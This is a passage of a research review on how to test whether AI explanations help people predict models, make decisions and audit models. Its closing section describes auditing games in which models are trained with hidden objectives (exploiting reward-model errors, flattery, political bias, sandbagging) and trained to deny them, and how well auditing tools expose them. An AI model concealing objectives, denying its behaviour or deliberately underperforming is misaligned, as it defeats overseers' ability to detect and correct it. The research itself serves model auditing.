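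In the counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicts the model's output for the edited version. The participant then repeats the task with an explanation of the original prediction. For example, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. One explanation came from LIME, which estimates each word's contribution by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. A participant could infer from these weights that the model would also rate the edited version as positive, which it did.

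People can also do well on these tests without understanding the model. The review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored it and judged the reviews correctly would predict its output equally often. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces the score for this strategy to 50%. They also required participants to predict the model's output for every input. Otherwise, a method that explained only a few easy cases could look better than one that helped a little with all of them.

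Their test had no control group. Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised this and assigned each person to a single condition. The control group went through the same training and tests but never saw an explanation, so practice should help both groups equally.

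### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can also raise people's accuracy by revealing the model's prediction. The LIME explanations included the model's predicted probability, so anyone shown one for a test input could see what the model predicted. Hase and Bansal avoided this in the forward test by explaining only the learning examples. Colin and colleagues also removed explanations during the test, but let participants look back at the training examples so that the test would not depend on memory.

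In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's classifications of wines, forests or people from five attributes, both with and without explanations. One group saw no explanations, a second saw how important each attribute was, and a third also saw which of the two labels each attribute favoured. In a smaller study, people who saw this last kind of explanation roughly added up the importance bars for each label and chose the larger total. This method works even for someone who doesn't know how the attributes affect the model.

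The results without explanations are therefore more informative about what people had learned. After ten training examples, people who trained with either kind of explanation generally predicted better than people who had never seen one, although the details varied between datasets. All of these participants had passed a comprehension check that excluded another 165 people, so the benefit may be smaller for people who find the display confusing.

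Removing obvious answers may not stop explanations from leaking them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran simulation tests with language models as the participants. In some tests, they replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0", so that the participant would have to learn what each class meant from the examples and explanations. They then added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class. It scored higher than every real method they compared it with because it revealed that Class 0 meant surgeon, even though it contained nothing about how the model recognises surgeons. Including such a dummy shows whether explanations can score well on a test by leaking the answer.

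### What the early tests found

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Only two of their 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. A method that showed students the model's most similar stored case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18. But with 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The intervals were also so wide that the study could easily have missed an improvement of 5 points.

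The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Ratings did not predict whether the student then got the counterfactual question right. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723 of them after screening. They compared six kinds of heat map on three image tasks. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model distinguished two families of leaves that lay people cannot easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. One group saw a placebo explanation, a map of the visually striking parts of the image, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about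 the model.

The table gives the average accuracy over three rounds of training and testing. Bold marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Placebo | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | **85%** | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | **83%** | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | **74%** | **85%** | 56% |
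| Grad-CAM | **82%** | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | **75%** | 83% | 55% |
| Gradient × Input | 66% | 80% | 57% |

SmoothGrad was the only method that clearly helped on two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues concluded from the placebo that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but people given the placebo did slightly better than the control group on leaves. The placebo results better support the conclusion that the real maps did not work merely by giving people something to look at.

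Colin and colleagues also measured the maps' faithfulness by deleting the pixels that each map ranked as most important. The more faithful methods were no more useful and, if anything, were slightly less so. A developer therefore could not have used this metric to choose the most useful map for these tasks. However, the comparison covers only six methods, and their maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so it does not show that faithfulness is irrelevant.

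Colin and colleagues suggest that the heat maps did not help with the foxes because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not which features it detects there. Knowing that the model uses the ears does not help someone who cannot tell which ear shape it associates with which fox. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes.

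### Varying how correct an explanation is

To isolate the effect of correctness, researchers need explanations that look alike but differ in correctness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such explanations for a simulated AI that sorted jagged curves into two classes. Each curve had 200 points, and its class depended on whether one 30-point stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a heat map, to find the right stretch. The map showed where to look but didn't reveal the class, so it could stay visible during the test.

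Baer and colleagues made the maps less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. They assigned 200 people to four groups. Each person made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of the map | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
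|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly better with fully correct maps than with maps that were 70% or 55% correct, and better at 85% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by an estimated 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Accuracy did not differ significantly between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 0.10, or two more errors in 20 predictions.

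They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. But people's accuracy at 70% was already only about 0.04 above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Unless worse maps misled people, the study could hardly have found a further loss of 0.10. The task may have been too hard at 70% to show any further harm.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. With fully correct maps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others were near chance. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Only 12 of the 23 who did well described the right pattern, so people can predict a model without being able to say how it works. Participants' own sense of whether they understood the AI was also unreliable. In the 55% group, average accuracy was barely above chance, but 37% still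 agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

This experiment shows that an explanation's correctness can matter to users, while the comparison of heat-map methods could not show whether it does. But every group saw a map, so the experiment does not measure how much the maps help compared with no explanation. It also does not show whether the worst maps were useless or drew people's attention to the wrong place.

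### Explanations that models write about themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and such explanations often imply how the model will answer other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such expectations. For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers discarded questions with no implied answer and calculated the explanation's precision:

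precision = (questions where the model gave the implied answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions with implied answers. It is low when an explanation implies answers only to near-copies of one question.

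GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But it said no when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision dropped from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations.

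Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without explanations. Guessing would be right half the time, but someone who saw only the model's first answer might do better than that, so a precision of 80% does not show that the explanations improved predictions by 30 percentage points.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added this comparison, using the same collection of general-knowledge questions. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then did the same again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. As a share of the room for improvement, the gain is:

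(0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) ≈ 0.05

The explanations therefore removed about 5% of the errors, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance alone could produce a gain of that size if people changed their answers to more than about 60 questions. There was also no control group, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions a second time.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the increase in confidence is much clearer than the increase in accuracy. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

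Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains. They also express uplift as a share of the room for improvement, a measure they call normalized simulatability gain. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about people's records, such as whether a patient has heart disease.

| | Test with people | Test with language models |
|---|---|---|
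| Who made the predictions | 28 volunteers | Five language models |
| Models explained | GPT-4 | 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Original question | General knowledge | Mostly classifying a person's record |
| Follow-up question | Edited or newly written | Mostly a real record with at most two features changed |
| Gain in accuracy | 2 points | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| Share of room for improvement | 5% | 11% to 36.5% |

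The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. If an explanation of a diagnosis identifies the patient's age as decisive, and the follow-up patient differs only in age, the explanation bears directly on the prediction. With general-knowledge questions, the follow-up often depends on facts that the explanation does not mention. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the reader also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

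The two tests also used different predictors and explained different models, so the results do not show how much each difference matters. Giving people the patient records, or giving the five language models the general-knowledge questions, would help separate these effects.

Although Mayne and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that the explanations are faithful, most of it evidently came from reasons that another model could give without knowing how the original model reached its answer. When they replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the gain was still 88% to 95% as large. For the Qwen 3 models, it fell from 34.2% to 31.2%. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations was consistent across families and may reflect some self-knowledge.

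Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Language models are much cheaper than human participants, but a result like Mayne and colleagues' applies to people only if models and people use explanations in similar ways. Hong and Roth asked language models the same questions they asked their volunteers. The models' predictions matched people's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. If both groups answered "yes" half the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.2.

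Those figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two models. Averaged over the seven types of follow-up question, GPT-4.1 matched people only 57% of the time. A model that predicts more accurately can be a poorer substitute for people because it gets questions right that people get wrong.

In a more encouraging result, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between people. On a harder task about which of two replies a model would prefer, the values were 0.30 and 0.27. But the researchers had asked what answer an explanation logically implied, with detailed instructions and a qualifying exam. Agreement on that is probably easier to reach than on a guess about what a model will do.

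Even if language models and people often gave the same answers, explanations might not improve their accuracy by similar amounts. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the average accuracy of the two language models by about 0.15 and 0.30, compared with 0.02 for people. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of the questions without explanations and 77% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.66, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 0.81 to 0.85. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen by about 0.14 instead of 0.30.

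People gained most, 6 points, on follow-ups that added background facts to the original question, while both language models gained least on these when given the same GPT-4 explanations. The 6-point gain could be noise, because there were only 100 human predictions per type of question, but the comparison doesn't support using the models to decide which explanations help people most.

Another problem, which Poché and colleagues identified, is that a language model may solve the task itself and barely use the explanation. In their tests, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. Yet language models that were given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they often made the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. One method described the concept behind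 "dentist" with words about professors and PhDs, and another used words about teeth and dentistry, but the two methods had identical average scores.

These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may use explanations more. Using several models does not necessarily solve the problem, because three of the four that Poché and colleagues tested gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. Poché and colleagues recommend using tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from prior knowledge and including more of the classifier's errors in the test.

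Bin Rawshan and colleagues tried to simulate people more directly by writing programs that imitated the strategies they had observed, including forgetting old examples and paying attention to only a few attributes. These programs assigned higher probability to participants' actual answers than standard machine-learning models did. The average accuracy of the simulated participants also closely matched that of the real ones, but the researchers had tuned the simulation to the same people. They recommend using the simulation to form hypotheses and then testing them on real users.

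When the intended user is an AI system, such as an automated auditor, a language model is the right participant. For explanations meant for people, researchers could first test a sample of good, bad and placebo explanations on both people and language models. If the explanations that help people most also help the models most, researchers could use the models to screen a larger set and then test a shortlist with people.

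## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

Someone who can predict a model's output may still make bad decisions with its help. A doctor who knows that a model will diagnose pneumonia still has to work out whether the patient has it. Prediction tests also require people to study the explanation, whereas at work they can ignore it or accept the model's advice without reading the explanation closely.

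Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested two tasks with the same simulated AI. The AI judged from a photo whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each answer either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people saw the AI's advice and explanations and made the decision themselves.

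| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this format | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: share who preferred this format | 37% | 63% |

People making decisions caught the AI's mistakes more often with similar plates than with ingredient lists, but accuracy on the prediction task did not reflect this difference. They also preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people making decisions followed the AI's advice without making the effort to check the ingredient lists.

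### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Explanations can make people accept more of both. Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions. Each cell gives the number of cases without explanations, then with them.

| | AI is right (75 cases) | AI is wrong (25 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the advice | 60 → 66 | 10 → 16 |
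| Person rejects the advice | 15 → 9 | 15 → 9 |

With explanations, people agree with the AI in 82 cases, up from 70 without them. The number of correct decisions, shown in the top left and bottom right cells, stays at 75 (60 + 15 without explanations, 66 + 9 with them).

A study can't detect overreliance on AI advice unless it includes cases where the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct. Anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy, so the study can't show that the explanations improved their judgement.

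The same problem arises when the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in many earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI alone 87.0%. People who saw the AI's advice and explanations were right 74.6% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the advice.

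More agreement can still be worth having if the advice is usually right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The overall effect is:

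0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

The students made better decisions on average, apparently because the advice was mostly good rather than because the explanations helped them recognise bad advice. If the two effects stayed the same, the benefit would disappear for an AI that was right only 44% of the time. The average also doesn't show who is harmed. If missing a disease is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a net gain of 3.3 points could still leave patients worse off.

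### Adding explanations to AI advice

To find out whether explanations do more than make people agree with the AI, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Everyone who received AI advice also saw how confident the AI was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

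On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw the words that most influenced the AI's answer scored 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have come to trust the AI less. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that only ten gave participants feedback on their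 performance during the main task.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed uncertain advice less often, which helps only if they can find a better answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states diagnosed patients from case descriptions with the help of AI predictions, and some also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below the baseline with biased models, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

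The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians therefore had enough evidence of bias to distrust the model, but apparently did not use it. The 4.4-point gain with the ordinary model includes the benefit of the AI's predictions, so it does not measure the effect of explanations alone.

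Another medical study measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from the effect of an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heat map was added. The second increase was not significant, and some of it could come from looking at the scans a third time.

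Explanations written by language models don't necessarily help people more than heat maps do, even though they are more fluent. In one experiment, 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 real entries to an innovation challenge run through MIT. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, they worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers judged their decisions against those of four human experts. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations alone improved the decisions. Adding a rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that studies of language-model explanations tend to measure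 trust and reliance, and that few measure how well people decide.

Poor faithfulness cannot explain all of these results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used models that first estimate concepts people understand, then calculate their answer from those estimates alone. In blackjack, the concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Showing people the estimates made them agree with the model more, but again did not significantly improve their accuracy. The blackjack study split 104 participants into eight groups of about 13, so it could easily have missed a real gain.

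Averaged across many studies, adding explanations to AI advice improves people's decisions at most slightly. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of heat-map studies, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected outcomes, but the explanations' characteristics had little effect.

### What ratings measure

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easier than measuring their decisions, but their answers can be misleading. In one of Bansal and colleagues' conditions, a person instead of the AI chose which phrases to highlight in the beer reviews, and participants saw phrases for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. In this condition, 70% of participants said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% when participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. However, the highlighted phrases did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

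People may also find an explanation convincing when the prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods that explain image classifiers with heat maps or comparisons to earlier images, in 19 studies with 950 participants. In one task, participants used the explanation to judge whether a prediction was right, without seeing the name of the predicted category. On average across six tests, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, compared with 71% for right predictions, so the explanations were only a weak signal of which predictions to trust.

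These tests had no group without explanations, so they don't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust. People may assume a prediction is right unless they see a reason to doubt it.

Such an assumption doesn't help in a harder task, where participants saw four possible predictions for an image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one. They succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For bird photos explained with Grad-CAM heat maps, they scored 71% when the model's top prediction was right, but only 26% when it was wrong. The heat maps therefore gave people almost no help when they needed to correct the model.

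The participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate, and they wanted the largest margin for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. After seeing their scores, they rated their understanding of the method lower, and several said they had expected to do better.

Ratings are the right way to measure whether users find an explanation clear, whether they want to use it and how confident it makes them. This matters to developers because people may abandon a tool they find confusing, even if it would help them. Comparing users' confidence with their accuracy can also reveal overconfidence.

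Many studies use a rating question that nobody has tested, so it is unclear whether the answers measure even the intended feeling. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a scale for how predictable a system seems to its users. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", and the score is the average. Schuff and colleagues started with 60 candidate statements and narrowed them down using expert reviews and interviews. They then tested the remaining statements on 200 people, each of whom saw one of five fictional classifiers designed to differ in predictability.

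This testing provides two kinds of evidence that a single improvised question lacks. First, the scores differed between the classifiers, with significant differences for six of the ten pairs. Second, people answered the six statements consistently. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of statements and the average correlation between them, here 0.804:

alpha = (6 × 0.804) / (1 + 5 × 0.804) ≈ 0.96

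An alpha near 1 means that the average score contains little random error from the choice of statements, but it doesn't show that people who feel able to predict a system can do so. To test that, Schuff and colleagues had another 200 people predict the outputs of a simple sentiment classifier. The correlation between their scores on the scale and the accuracy of their predictions was only 0.05.

Adding random noise to the classifier made people worse at predicting it, but they did not rate it as less predictable. Heat maps led to higher ratings than bar charts of the same information but did not significantly affect accuracy. In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who found the system more predictable predicted it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse. The scale is therefore a good way to measure whether an explanation makes a system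 feel predictable, but researchers still have to test whether the explanation improves people's predictions or decisions.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

If an explanation makes people too trusting, telling them how likely the AI is to be right might work better. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the two on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. In the puzzles, people chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in each test. *Error recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one, so:

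accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with right answers + 0.4 × error recovery

The table shows the results, with accuracy in the first row calculated from this formula.

| Task and support | Agreement when AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
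| LSAT: AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people recovered from less than half as many errors with explanations as with probabilities. The paper's original title, *The Persuasion Paradox*, suggests that explanations persuade people without helping them. The revised version is more cautious and describes the gap in recovery as not statistically significant. It reports a p-value of .055 for the differences in recovery among all four kinds of AI support, just above the usual threshold of .05.

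A p-value of .055 means that if the kinds of support worked equally well, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in 18. It is not evidence that they do work equally well. Each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the two rates represent about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80.

The groups also received advice from different models, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the kinds of support. The puzzle results therefore justify a larger experiment that uses one model throughout, but they don't establish that explanations hide errors.

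Cohen and colleagues also had 27 students solve puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Confidence also rose much more than accuracy in Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations.

On the LSAT, by contrast, AI explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the answer alone, and people with explanations were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by always following the AI. They accepted more right answers and recovered from more wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. All four groups saw answers from the same model, ChatGPT-5, so a difference between models cannot explain the gain. The accuracy result is better supported than the recovery result, because the paper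 reports identical test statistics for both, probably by mistake, and gives separate comparisons between groups only for accuracy.

### Where explanations helped

The LSAT questions and their explanations were both text, so a reader could compare each step of the argument with the passage and notice if a step did not follow. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the different results, but the two tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations.

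The similar plates that Buçinca and colleagues showed people were also easy to check. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photos could see the mistake. Across both formats, people with explanations made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's advice. This gain is less certain than the reported p-value of .02 implies, because Buçinca and colleagues seem to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations.

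*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. AI has often been far more accurate than people at detecting deception, so some of this improvement may come from people following the AI more often. Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong would show how much.

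Being able to check an explanation is evidently not enough to improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues' participants could compare the highlighted words with the rest of the review, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could see that the model was using irrelevant information. Experts' explanations of the LSAT questions were in words, as the AI's were, but people did much worse with the experts' explanations. People may also need to notice a problem quickly, know that it is a reason to reject the advice, and be able to find the right answer themselves.

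The comparison between similar plates and ingredient lists comes closest to testing this idea because only the explanation changed, but the two formats differed in more than how easy they were to check. A more direct test would give people the same explanation with and without the evidence they need to check it, such as the passage an argument cites, and compare how often they reject wrong advice.

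## Testing whether explanations help auditors investigate a model

Someone who takes advice from a model judges one answer at a time, while an auditor has the more open task of finding out whether a model has a fault that nobody has described yet. Explanations might help because a fault that stays hidden in conversation may still show in the model's activations. But when an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the audit failed or the model has no fault.

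### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a behaviour into a model and test whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. They usually also train the model to deny the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they know the right answer and can calculate a tool's uplift.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with four teams of people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Three of the four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). People can therefore uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools help, because teams also differ in skill. A team can't play again with different tools once it has learned the answer.

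### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

An AI auditor can audit the same model many times without remembering the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built one and tested it on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

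The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits per configuration, 16 for each target model.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target and returned all the replies, so it needed no access to the target's activations. The next two best tools worked similarly, with success rates of 53.2% and 51.6%.

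Five other tools did use activations. Three produce explanations: an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model into words. The other two change the activations and show how the model's replies differ. The table shows the average effect of all five compared with chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success rate |
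|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Averaged over the four rows, the effect is close to zero. Much of this is because one tool, which adjusts the activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone, still far less than the gain of at least 16 points from each of the three best prompting tools.

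Anyone who can read a model's activations can normally send it prompts too, so an interpretability tool should be compared with good prompting as well as with plain chat. In one example, the auditor had to find a planted behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16, and the activation oracle in 14. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 672 combinations of model and tool, so it doesn't show how often an SAE helps.

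Prompting alone may not uncover every kind of behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

Allowing ten guesses inflates the success rates, because wrong guesses aren't penalized and an auditor that always lists flattery will sometimes be right without having seen any evidence of it. This should affect all the configurations about equally, so the comparisons between tools are more informative than the absolute rates. But a developer who had to follow up ten suspicions about every model would also want to know how many were false.

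### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an auditor. They had a language model judge whether each tool's output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it.

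First, the auditor may hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered one of the prompting tools, the auditor never used it, and its success rate with that tool was no better than with chat alone. The 58.0% success rate came from a version of the same tool that wrote the prompts automatically.

Second, a tool can distract the auditor. One tool gave auditors summaries of another automated auditor's conversations with the target. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which was not a planted behaviour. Auditors with this tool succeeded 30.9% of the time, although it helped with some behaviours that emerge over several turns of conversation.

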